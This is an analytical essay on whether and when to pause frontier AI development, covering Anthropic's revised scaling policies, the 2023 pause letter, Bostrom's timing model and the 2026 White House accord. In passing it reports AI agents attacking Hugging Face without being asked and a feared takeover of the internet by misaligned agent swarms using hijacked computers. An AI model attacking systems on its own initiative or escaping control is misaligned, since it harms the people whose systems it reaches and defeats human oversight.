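Having a frontier model got Anthropic the government's attention, but not always its cooperation. In June 2026, Council on Foreign Relations analysts described reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on cyber operations. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models.

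The dispute with the Pentagon was more serious. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk. A California court found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

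That ruling counts against the influence argument, because the government treated the company's control over a frontier model as a reason to exclude it. But Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon only because it had built a model the Pentagon wanted. The company also showed that it would give up business and the government's goodwill over a principle.

### What became of the promise to pause alone

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development of stronger models whenever it could not keep up with the required safeguards. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute, a measure of computing power adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. If a model came close to the next danger level and the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop until they were. The company also promised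 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

This promise did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous too. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, repeated that the policy implicitly required the company to pause in these circumstances.

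Over the next three years, Anthropic changed both the promise and the exceptions.

| Policy | When Anthropic would stop or delay | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Its safeguards fall behind its models | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe |
| October 2024 | It lacks the security required for models as capable as the one it is training | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
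| From February 2026 | It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| From February 2026 | Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic's are worse | It matches their measures, or one of them turns out to be careless |

The most important change in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was in another footnote, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them, because its own models would then add only a little to the total risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to act. The promise about finances became one to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy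 a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

The 2025 version also narrowed the security standard that Anthropic was about to adopt, which no longer required it to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the dangers in question did not depend on such thefts. That may well be true, but it made the change the same month it put the standard into effect.

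On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

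Anthropic's main reason was that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up the promise because of what it predicted would happen if it ever had to keep it. It also said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that the strongest security standard would probably require help from governments.

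The case for being open about this is fairly strong. Williams and Freund think Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and that a promise it didn't mean to keep would have given it a reason to deny that a model was dangerous. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects to the loss of firm commitments but says breaking them openly is better than breaking them quietly later. Still, many people had understood the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

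The new policy does not forbid a pause, and since April 2026 it has stated that the company would strongly consider one even where no commitment applies. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals are dangerous too, its board and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the two conditions for delay.

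### Can the argument tell Anthropic to stop?

Anthropic's 2026 policy makes no promise to delay in the situation the company expects, a close race in which one competitor is reckless. That situation is also what worries most people who want a slowdown. The policy says that Anthropic will wait if it is far ahead, but only until the lead is nearly gone, and that if all its serious competitors are careful, it will be at least as careful. Anthropic could hardly have shown that nobody was near it in 2026, because OpenAI released a leading model of its own that year.

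The reasoning behind this gap is sounder for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so one more weak model may add little danger. But each developer can lose control of its own system. If four developers each run an independent 5% risk of doing so, the total risk is about 18.5%. If one stops while the other three continue, the total falls to about 14.3%, so that developer was adding 4.3 percentage points, nearly all of its own 5% risk. It would add little only if all four were likely to fail together.

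Anthropic extended the argument to every pause by a single laboratory in *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 appeal for a joint pause. It argued that a unilateral pause would change who leads without giving the world the wider deliberation it needs (summarized in Quartz). It would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would "agree to stop under the same conditions", as quoted in Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote that week that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). This principle is a good reason not to let one company set the pace for others, but any company can still slow its own work.

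The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* objects that a laboratory which asks the industry to agree on when to stop will keep building until the industry agrees. Days before the statement, Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing, after raising money at a valuation of $965 billion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the company was winning the race it complained about. None of this makes Anthropic's reasoning wrong, but a company that owes its investors rapid growth will find it harder to stop than one that has planned its finances around a possible pause.

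A long pause by one company might well change only who leads. That claim is much weaker for a short pause. OpenAI remained among the leaders and kept its influence after its partial pause in August 2026.

Amodei did name one condition for stopping when he wrote in November 2026 that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He called it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first and partly because he believes that AI can be built safely.

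This is a real concession, because by the reasoning of the June statement, Anthropic's departure would still hand the lead to someone else. Amodei's answer fits the replacement formula, since a careful builder has nothing to offer if nobody can build the system safely. But the 2023 condition concerned a particular model and a list of safeguards that testers could check, while the 2026 condition concerns what Anthropic's leaders believe about AI in general. They could fail to make several models safe and still believe they would succeed with the next one.

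### The effectiveness trap

Government officials have used the same reasoning to justify staying in their jobs. James Thomson worked on East Asia in the State Department and the White House until 1966, while the United States was going to war in Vietnam. In his 1968 Atlantic article *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, he tried to explain why so many officials who doubted the war had said so little. He blamed what he called the "effectiveness trap". An official's most valuable asset is a reputation for being effective, and opposing the president too often will destroy it, so the official gives way on one issue to be heard on the next. Thomson noticed that even rich and famous men kept quiet to keep their access to power.

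He also described what happened to those who did speak, such as George Ball, the under secretary of state. Ball argued against escalation so regularly that his colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. They listened politely and felt they had considered the other side, and Ball felt he had done his duty, but the escalation continued. Anyone who judged Ball's influence by how often the president heard him would have overestimated it.

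Thomson didn't think everyone should have resigned. He accepted that an official who stays may prevent some bad decisions, and that one who leaves gives up even that small chance. But this is true on every day of a career, however badly things are going.

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains why. People who dislike what an organization is doing can leave (exit) or complain from inside (voice). Managers listen to complaints more carefully when they know the person might leave. But if the organization can do great public harm, its members may feel more obliged to stay the worse it becomes, because they believe they are preventing something even worse. They then find it hardest to leave when they have the most reason to, and their complaints lose force because nobody expects them to go. Rotblat escaped this at Los Alamos because he was building the bomb to counter the German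 threat, so he knew what would end his reason for staying.

The comparison doesn't fully fit Anthropic. Thomson's officials were silent, whereas Amodei constantly warns about AI in public, and the company publishes reports on the risk from its own models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz approves of the August 2026 report for covering both the absolute risk and the risk that Anthropic adds to everyone else's, but he complains that the company concedes objections in it without changing its conclusions. That sounds a little like Ball's situation, except that Anthropic is both the critic and the colleagues who listen politely.

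Hirschman also discusses the boycott, which combines exit and voice because participants leave but offer to return if the organization changes. A laboratory would be doing much the same if it stopped training and offered to resume once its rivals had adopted a specific safeguard. Williams and Freund thought a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act together. The company's argument that a lone pause only changes who leads doesn't account for this effect.

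Safety researchers inside a company depend on its tolerance. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement.

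Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety. A month later OpenAI gave METR formal access, which suggests that the company objected more to researchers deciding for themselves what to share than to outside evaluation. Under either account, the colleagues who remained may have learned that a researcher can quickly lose a position inside the company, and that the easiest way to protect their own was to save their objections for something more important.

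### When influence has to be spent

Anthropic can use some kinds of influence without losing them. If it publishes a safety method and OpenAI adopts it, Anthropic can publish another next year. If such examples reduce the total risk by more each year than Anthropic's presence adds by speeding up the race, the company is right to stay at the frontier, even if it never refuses anyone anything. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to know whether they do.

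Suppose instead that its presence adds half a percentage point of risk a year on balance. Staying then makes sense only if the company will eventually do something that puts its position in danger, such as refusing a government or halting its own training. If a well-chosen refusal has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by three points, it is worth 1.5 points on average, as much as three years of staying will add. A company that always expects a more important moment later will keep adding half a point a year and never collect the 1.5. (The figures are invented, but the result is the same for any yearly cost above zero.)

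People who stay for the sake of influence should say in advance what would make them use it, even if using it meant losing it. If they can't name such a condition, their argument would justify any conduct, because there will always be a later decision to influence. The condition also has to be one that could be met in the future they expect. For example, if they expect at least one rival to be reckless, a promise to stop if every rival is careful commits them to little.

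Anthropic met this standard with the Pentagon. It named two uses of its models that it would not accept, and it suffered consequences for refusing them. Its July 2026 policy on training more capable models set no comparable limit for a close race with a careless rival. In November, Amodei announced first voluntary steps towards his proposed rules, which include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and said he hoped to formalize the steps later. A numerical limit that applied whatever OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory did would be the kind of limit the standard requires.

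The company's own experience suggests a difficulty with this. When crossing a threshold triggers an expensive pause, the people who would pay for the pause also decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and they will be tempted to say it hasn't. But Anthropic no longer has to be the only judge. It could promise to stop training for, say, two months if the METR staff inside the company reported that Anthropic had not shown a new model to be safe. A pause that short would let Anthropic stay near the frontier, and METR wouldn't lose any revenue from it.

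## From the 2023 pause letter to 2026: too early, then too late

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that covered all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

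The signatories also said that laboratories and outside experts should use the six months to write shared safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Independent experts would audit the protocols. Meanwhile, policymakers would set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research.

OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. The signatories replied, "That point is now." OpenAI had not said how to recognize that point, and the signatories offered no measurement showing it had arrived.

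### What the critics said in 2023

Some of the most careful objections came from people who agreed that AI was dangerous. In the autumn of 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many of them publish, held a debate on pausing AI. Scott Alexander reports in his summary, *Pause For Thought*, that the organizers found nobody to defend a simple six-month pause. Many participants had signed the letter, but as a compromise between the different things they really wanted.

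One complaint was that a six-month pause would be useless because companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big model. Another was that it would create a "compute overhang", in which hardware would keep improving during the pause and developers could afterwards jump straight to a much stronger model without having found the faults in weaker ones.

These two complaints undermine each other. If nobody was going to train a larger model within six months, the pause would have changed nothing, so it could not have caused a jump either. A six-month pause also could not store up much more than six months of progress. The overhang is a more serious objection to a pause of several years, but its size would depend on how the pause was designed. Governments could restrict new data centers during the pause, or let developers increase the size of their models gradually afterwards. In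 *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) reasonably doubted that governments would manage a gradual return, but for reasons of politics rather than hardware: countries outside the pause would be catching up, and politicians would be under pressure to end the pause quickly.

Belrose also argued that past models were too weak to learn from. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. She thought the theories they developed without one had achieved very little and may even have misled people, and she expected a pause to bring back those conditions. Her critics replied that training a chatbot to behave nicely shows little about whether it has good goals.

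Others wanted to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, which Grace had conceded in 2022 might be the best use of a limited delay. Suppose Western developers are about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind. Under what Alexander calls a "surgical pause", they would stop then, for just under two years. But they may not know how close they are to danger or how far ahead of China they are. Advocates of an immediate pause added that nobody can get a last-minute pause without having campaigned for it long before.

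Some people who had doubts about a pause did not think it was too early. In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky put the chance of AI transforming the world within a few years above 10%, and thought nobody could prepare adequately in that time. He would have chosen an immediate worldwide pause, but was less sure about one that only some developers joined.

### What to do with the extra time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees with the critics that a pause made little sense in 2023. He writes that the question was always what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

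By September 2026 Amodei thought that had changed. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He gave two reasons to slow down now. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

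His judgement about 2023 benefits from hindsight. When the signatories wrote their letter, nobody could be sure that the next few models would be harmless. He also answers only half of their proposal. Alignment researchers may need powerful models to experiment on, but legislators can write liability rules or set up a regulator without them. Governments could have done those things without a pause, and the signatories wanted them to start in parallel with one. So the weakness of the models was a good argument against pausing in 2023, but a poor one for delaying the rules and the regulator.

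### Unripe time

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a dilemma that fits this debate. While a technology is young, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that groups with an interest in the technology have by then grown up around it and resist any change.

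Collingridge proposed ways around his dilemma, though people often cite it as a reason for despair. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping options open, making decisions that can be reversed, and preventing a technology from becoming entrenched. For AI, this would mean building the means to slow down before anyone knows whether a slowdown will be needed. David Manheim proposed something similar in the 2023 debate. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power at once, make clear that existing laws applied to AI, and commit themselves to building an international system of regulation. He accused Belrose of attacking a temporary pause that nobody was proposing. But her confusion was understandable, because he also said in the same exchange that he wanted immediate action to stop larger and more dangerous models.

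The classicist Francis Cornford made fun of bad arguments about timing in *Microcosmographia Academica* (1908), a satirical guide to university politics. His "principle of unripe time" is that people should not do what they now think right, because the moment at which they think it right has not yet come. He compared time to the medlar, a fruit that goes rotten before it is ripe. He observed that nothing gets done until everyone has been convinced of it for so long that it is time to do something else.

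The joke doesn't refute anyone who has a real reason to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that acting too early can do harm. After a premature pause, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. If nobody acts on a warning and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to whoever gave it. This has already happened to some extent. When Anthropic asked in June 2026 for the option to slow down, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) recalled that the same people had worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now seems quaint, but allowed that they might be right this time.

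### Too late to slow down

By 2026 many people thought it was too late to slow down. Amodei had said in an earlier interview that stopping AI was impossible, because foreign adversaries would carry on and trillions of dollars of capital worked against it. Both obstacles remained when he called for slower progress in September. He hasn't contradicted himself, because he still thinks a complete halt is infeasible. His example shows that obstacles that rule out a halt may still leave room for a slowdown.

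Investment makes slowing down more expensive but not impossible, as Collingridge's own words imply. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a different problem because nobody can recall them after release, and other people can keep adapting them during a pause. This limits how much a pause can reduce misuse of existing models, but it is a much weaker objection to delaying stronger ones, which don't exist yet and so can't be downloaded.

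Antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs, makes a more thorough case in a conversation reproduced in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026). Antra argues that a huge amount of computing power is already untracked, and that any real threat of regulation would push more of it onto the black market. Countries get little out of a secret nuclear weapon, but AI is useful to its owner even in secret, so the temptation to cheat would be very strong. Antra doubts that any agreement could prevent cheating for more than three or four years, and thinks it would probably fail sooner.

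Even if this estimate is right, it does not show that a slowdown is too late. Amodei thinks one or two extra years would make a large difference, and a delay of that length might fit within antra's limit. The estimate is a much better argument against a ban meant to last for decades.

Antra adds that it is enough to "be right once", meaning that a single real weakness would make a pause infeasible. That would be true if a pause needed every part to be perfect, but an agreement that some people evade can still slow everyone else down, and may slow the evaders too. Someone who finds a weakness therefore has to say how much it would shorten the delay. Otherwise they can dismiss any design, since every design has some weakness.

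Someone who called a pause premature in 2023 and calls it impossible in 2026 should be able to say when, between those dates, the time was right. If there was no such time, the objection was never about timing. But mostly different people make the two arguments, and someone who makes only one of them doesn't need to answer this question.

### What would have changed the critics' minds

A timing argument is testable if the person making it says in advance which capability, incident or date would change the answer. Few critics did this precisely in 2023.

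OpenAI's "at some point" gave no test for when that point had arrived. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry might have to pace AI development. He was responding to evidence, but nobody could have predicted his response from what OpenAI had written. Supporters of a surgical pause named a condition, the approach of dangerous AI, but no measurement that would show it. If Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months, the time for the pause they support has arrived or is very close.

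Gerald Monroe, a commenter in the 2023 debate, reasonably asked for a benchmark that showed models behaving in ways that threatened humanity. The attack on Hugging Face partly answers him because it shows AI agents attacking targets that nobody had given them, but it doesn't show that such agents would threaten humanity.

Belrose put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1% to 2%, and the chance that an effective global pause would lead to tyranny at 30% to 40%. She also thought such a pause was very unlikely to happen. Assuming both outcomes are equally bad and a pause would remove all the alignment risk, she would have reason to support a global pause only if she thought the alignment risk was about twenty times higher. Her position is demanding but not self-sealing, because evidence about alignment could raise her estimate.

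She based her optimism partly on how well developers had trained language models to behave. The 2026 incidents weaken that evidence, though how much is open to argument. One commentator quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* compares the tests behind such incidents to locking a violent drunk in a liquor store. In ordinary use, the same models seem to avoid the situations that lead them to misbehave, but developers also need to know what a model will do in situations it did not choose.

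The clearest condition was Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company withdrew that promise in February 2026. A month earlier, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had set a vaguer condition, writing that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" (quoted in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*). By September he was calling for a slowdown. He had named a kind of evidence, seen some and changed his position, but nobody else could have used his condition to predict when he would.

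### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is known for warning about the risks of superintelligence, but in his 2026 paper he argues that people will also die if we wait. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure disease and aging. If people who survived its creation could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40, building it at once would raise average remaining life expectancy even at a 97% risk of killing everyone, compared with never building it.

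If waiting is also possible, the best delay depends on how fast safety improves. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the risk of catastrophe starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the delay that maximizes life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The table gives some results of the formula, in years.

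| Risk at the start | Risk falls 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | no delay | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting gains too little to be worth the deaths in the meantime. When it improves very fast, developers don't need to wait long. The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate and the risk is high.

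Bostrom then adds the point that critics made about weak models in 2023. He assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it, because they can then study the system itself. In this version, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", the best plan is often to pause at that point for a few months or years, and sometimes to hurry towards it.

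In another version, developers don't know how risky their system is, but they can test it. The chance that the system fails a test equals its risk of causing catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. The developers begin by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, so their average estimate is 50%. If they tested the system straight away, one pass would lower that estimate to about 20% and one failure would raise it to about 80%. So they should decide which test results would make them deploy the system and which would make them wait, rather than fix a date in advance. Bostrom stresses that testing is of little use unless the people in charge let the results change their decision.

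The mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the 2023 letter, was appalled by Bostrom's argument. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, asks for nobody's consent, and ignores what most people would say if offered a very long life at a high risk of killing everyone. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also accuses Bostrom of a motte and bailey, because Bostrom can always retreat from his conclusions by saying that he only worked out what follows from one moral view.

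That charge is partly fair. Bostrom states the paper's limits in its subtitle, and in the forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that important factors outside the paper also affect the best timing. But "swift to harbor" is still practical advice based on an analysis that leaves out future generations. Bostrom showed in 2003 that when future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

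The advice also assumes that developers who hurry to the harbor will be able to stop there. Bostrom says that a leader can pause on its own only until a competitor catches up, and that any lead in 2026 amounts to a few months. If developers race and arrive together, none of them may be able to wait for the longer periods his model recommends. Anyone following his advice should therefore arrange the pause before hurrying, which again means preparing early.

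### When a pause should end

Advocates of a pause have to say when it would end, just as critics have to say when one could begin. The 2023 proposals differed as much on when a pause should end as on when it should start.

| Proposal | When it would start | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Immediately | After at least six months, with protocols that make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" |
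| Surgical pause | Just before AI becomes dangerous | Just before a rival catches up |
| Regulatory pause | Once enough countries agree | When a regulator is ready to judge new models |
| Total stop | Immediately | When governments can no longer enforce it, perhaps after decades |

Outsiders could easily check whether a regulator had started work, and could estimate whether a rival was catching up. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" is much harder to check, because nobody has agreed on what evidence would remove the doubt. Manheim wrote after the debate that most people pessimistic about alignment are open to evidence that a particular system is safe. During the debate, though, he had said that the standard for proving safety was higher than anything anyone thought feasible. If he is right, advocates who share his view are asking for a ban of unknown length and should say so.

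Matthew Barnett warned in the same debate that a temporary pause could easily become permanent, as the ban on nuclear tests above ground did. He also listed moratoria that ended quickly, such as the one biologists observed on recombinant DNA research in 1974. Bostrom describes how a pause could go on forever without anyone intending it. He imagines a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps deciding that now is not the moment. If people in good health always control the decision, each generation may prefer to leave the risk to the next. This is the principle of unripe time again, applied to ending a pause.

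One reader who supports a pause dismissed most of Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire. In this reader's view, a pause has failed if countries cheat, work moves underground, or hardware keeps improving until the pause ends in a sudden jump. The reader thought a real pause would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms, and would last until there was a global consensus on lifting it.

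Advocates can reasonably define a real pause this way beforehand. If they say that a pause has to cover hardware, critics can ask whether governments would agree to that. But if advocates wait until a pause has gone wrong before calling it unreal, no failure could count against pausing. Critics could do the same by saying that any pause that worked was too small to be a real one.

The reader also claimed that even a failed pause might be less dangerous than racing ahead, and this claim does not depend on definitions. Advocates can support it by openly including failed pauses in their estimates of risk. Suppose a campaign has a 30% chance of producing a pause that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and a 70% chance of producing a botched one that adds 1 point. On average it lowers the risk by 0.8 points, so it is worth trying. If a botched pause would add 3 points instead,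 the campaign raises the risk by 0.6 points on average, whether or not advocates count the botched pause as a real one.

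## The 2026 call to pace AI development and the fear of losing the lead to China

The signatories of the 2023 letter asked the leading AI laboratories to stop. In 2026, people who ran those laboratories asked for slower progress, and the White House refused because it feared China would take the lead. The White House was making the usual argument about losing the lead, but by then there was enough data to test parts of it.

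### From the July statement to the White House accord

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. They worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, confirmed to Nolan that they wanted only the option to pause. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

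On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew 172 million views (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

Four days later Amodei published his September essay. He wrote that pacing meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, rather than halting training. His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what the others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could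 verify it. He added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

Altman replied within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." But five days later, *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) pointed out that neither man had defended the idea since President Donald Trump rejected it.

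Trump had done so at once. On September 13, in Ireland, he accepted that AI needed some regulation but named no rules, and blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" (PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). The next day he wrote: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS! We are leading China, and all others". He also claimed that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. David Sacks, his former AI czar, objected that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI without a regulatory framework. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, reports both replies.

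On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it and called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as a success in itself. In early December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

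### Whether the lead argument answered the proposal

Amodei's plan keeps the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips, and he did not want the United States to stop while China carried on. Trump's reply would have directly answered someone who did. Even Bauschard (2026), a critic of Amodei's essay, agrees with him in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

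Most of the plan does not threaten the American lead. Evaluators with employee-like access would not limit how fast a company works. An agreement with China would slow China too, and someone who doubts that China would keep it is making the infeasibility argument. Only limits agreed among democracies could shrink the American lead, because they would bind American laboratories but not Chinese ones. The lead argument is a fair objection to those limits, but its strength depends on how strict they are and how far behind China is. Trump discussed neither.

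His one factual claim, that the United States was ahead, is a reason to think it could slow down a little and stay ahead. If it had been behind, he would presumably have called that a reason to hurry. An official who would refuse to slow down in either case is not basing the decision on the lead. To make the argument testable, he would have to say how large a lead would be enough to allow a slowdown.

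Sacks's objection is also hard to reconcile with Trump's. If slowing down hands the lead to China, it does so whether companies slow down voluntarily or because of a law. Sacks was right that any company can slow its own work, but Amodei was asking for competitors to coordinate, and he said that some of the most useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

The administration had itself held up American AI companies that summer. Nolan reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two of its models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own after officials raised concerns. These measures delayed releases rather than research, though sales help pay for research. The officials responsible evidently did not think every delay would lose the race with China.

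China also did not behave as Trump's remark about it would suggest. Its Foreign Ministry criticized the calls for a slowdown on the same day, and its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition" would disrupt global AI governance. This is weak evidence about what China wants, because Beijing had reason to dislike an essay that describes it as a danger. But anyone who would have taken Chinese praise as proof that a slowdown serves China should take this criticism as at least slight evidence against that claim.

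### The lead in months, chips and deployed systems

Avi Parrack of the research organization Forethought has made the most detailed attempt to measure what the United States would give up by pacing AI development. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks only whether it would endanger national security. He considers, for example, a cap on the computing power that laboratories use for research, while they continue to deploy AI.

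Parrack estimates that the United States is only a few months ahead of China in research but several years ahead in computing power, with about nine times as much. A leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, presumably because more companies share the American total. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. But some research has to happen in sequence, so he thinks 3.5 times the computing power might make research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

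Those two figures fit a rule that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. Under that rule, an American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with about 29% of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security or paying customers. Parrack also suggests using twice as much computing power for research as China does, which by the same rule would still make American research about 1.4 times as fast as China's.

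How long the lead would last depends on how fast American research moves compared with Chinese research. The table assumes that the lead is four months, measured at China's pace, and that this pace stays constant. The last two columns give the cut in American research speed that would produce each result.

| American speed after the slowdown | The lead lasts | Cut, if US research is now 1.9 times as fast | Cut, if both are now equally fast |
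|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (a full stop) | 4 months | 100% | 100% |
| Half of China's | 8 months | 74% | 50% |
| 75% of China's | 16 months | 61% | 25% |
| 90% of China's | 40 months | 53% | 10% |
| Equal to China's | indefinitely | 47% | none |

The lead argument is right against a year-long full stop, since China would catch up after four months. Whether it is right against pacing depends on which country's research is now faster. If Parrack's figure is correct, American laboratories could cut their research speed by almost half without losing any of their lead. If the two countries are equally fast, any cut would shrink the lead, although a 10% cut would take more than three years to eliminate it.

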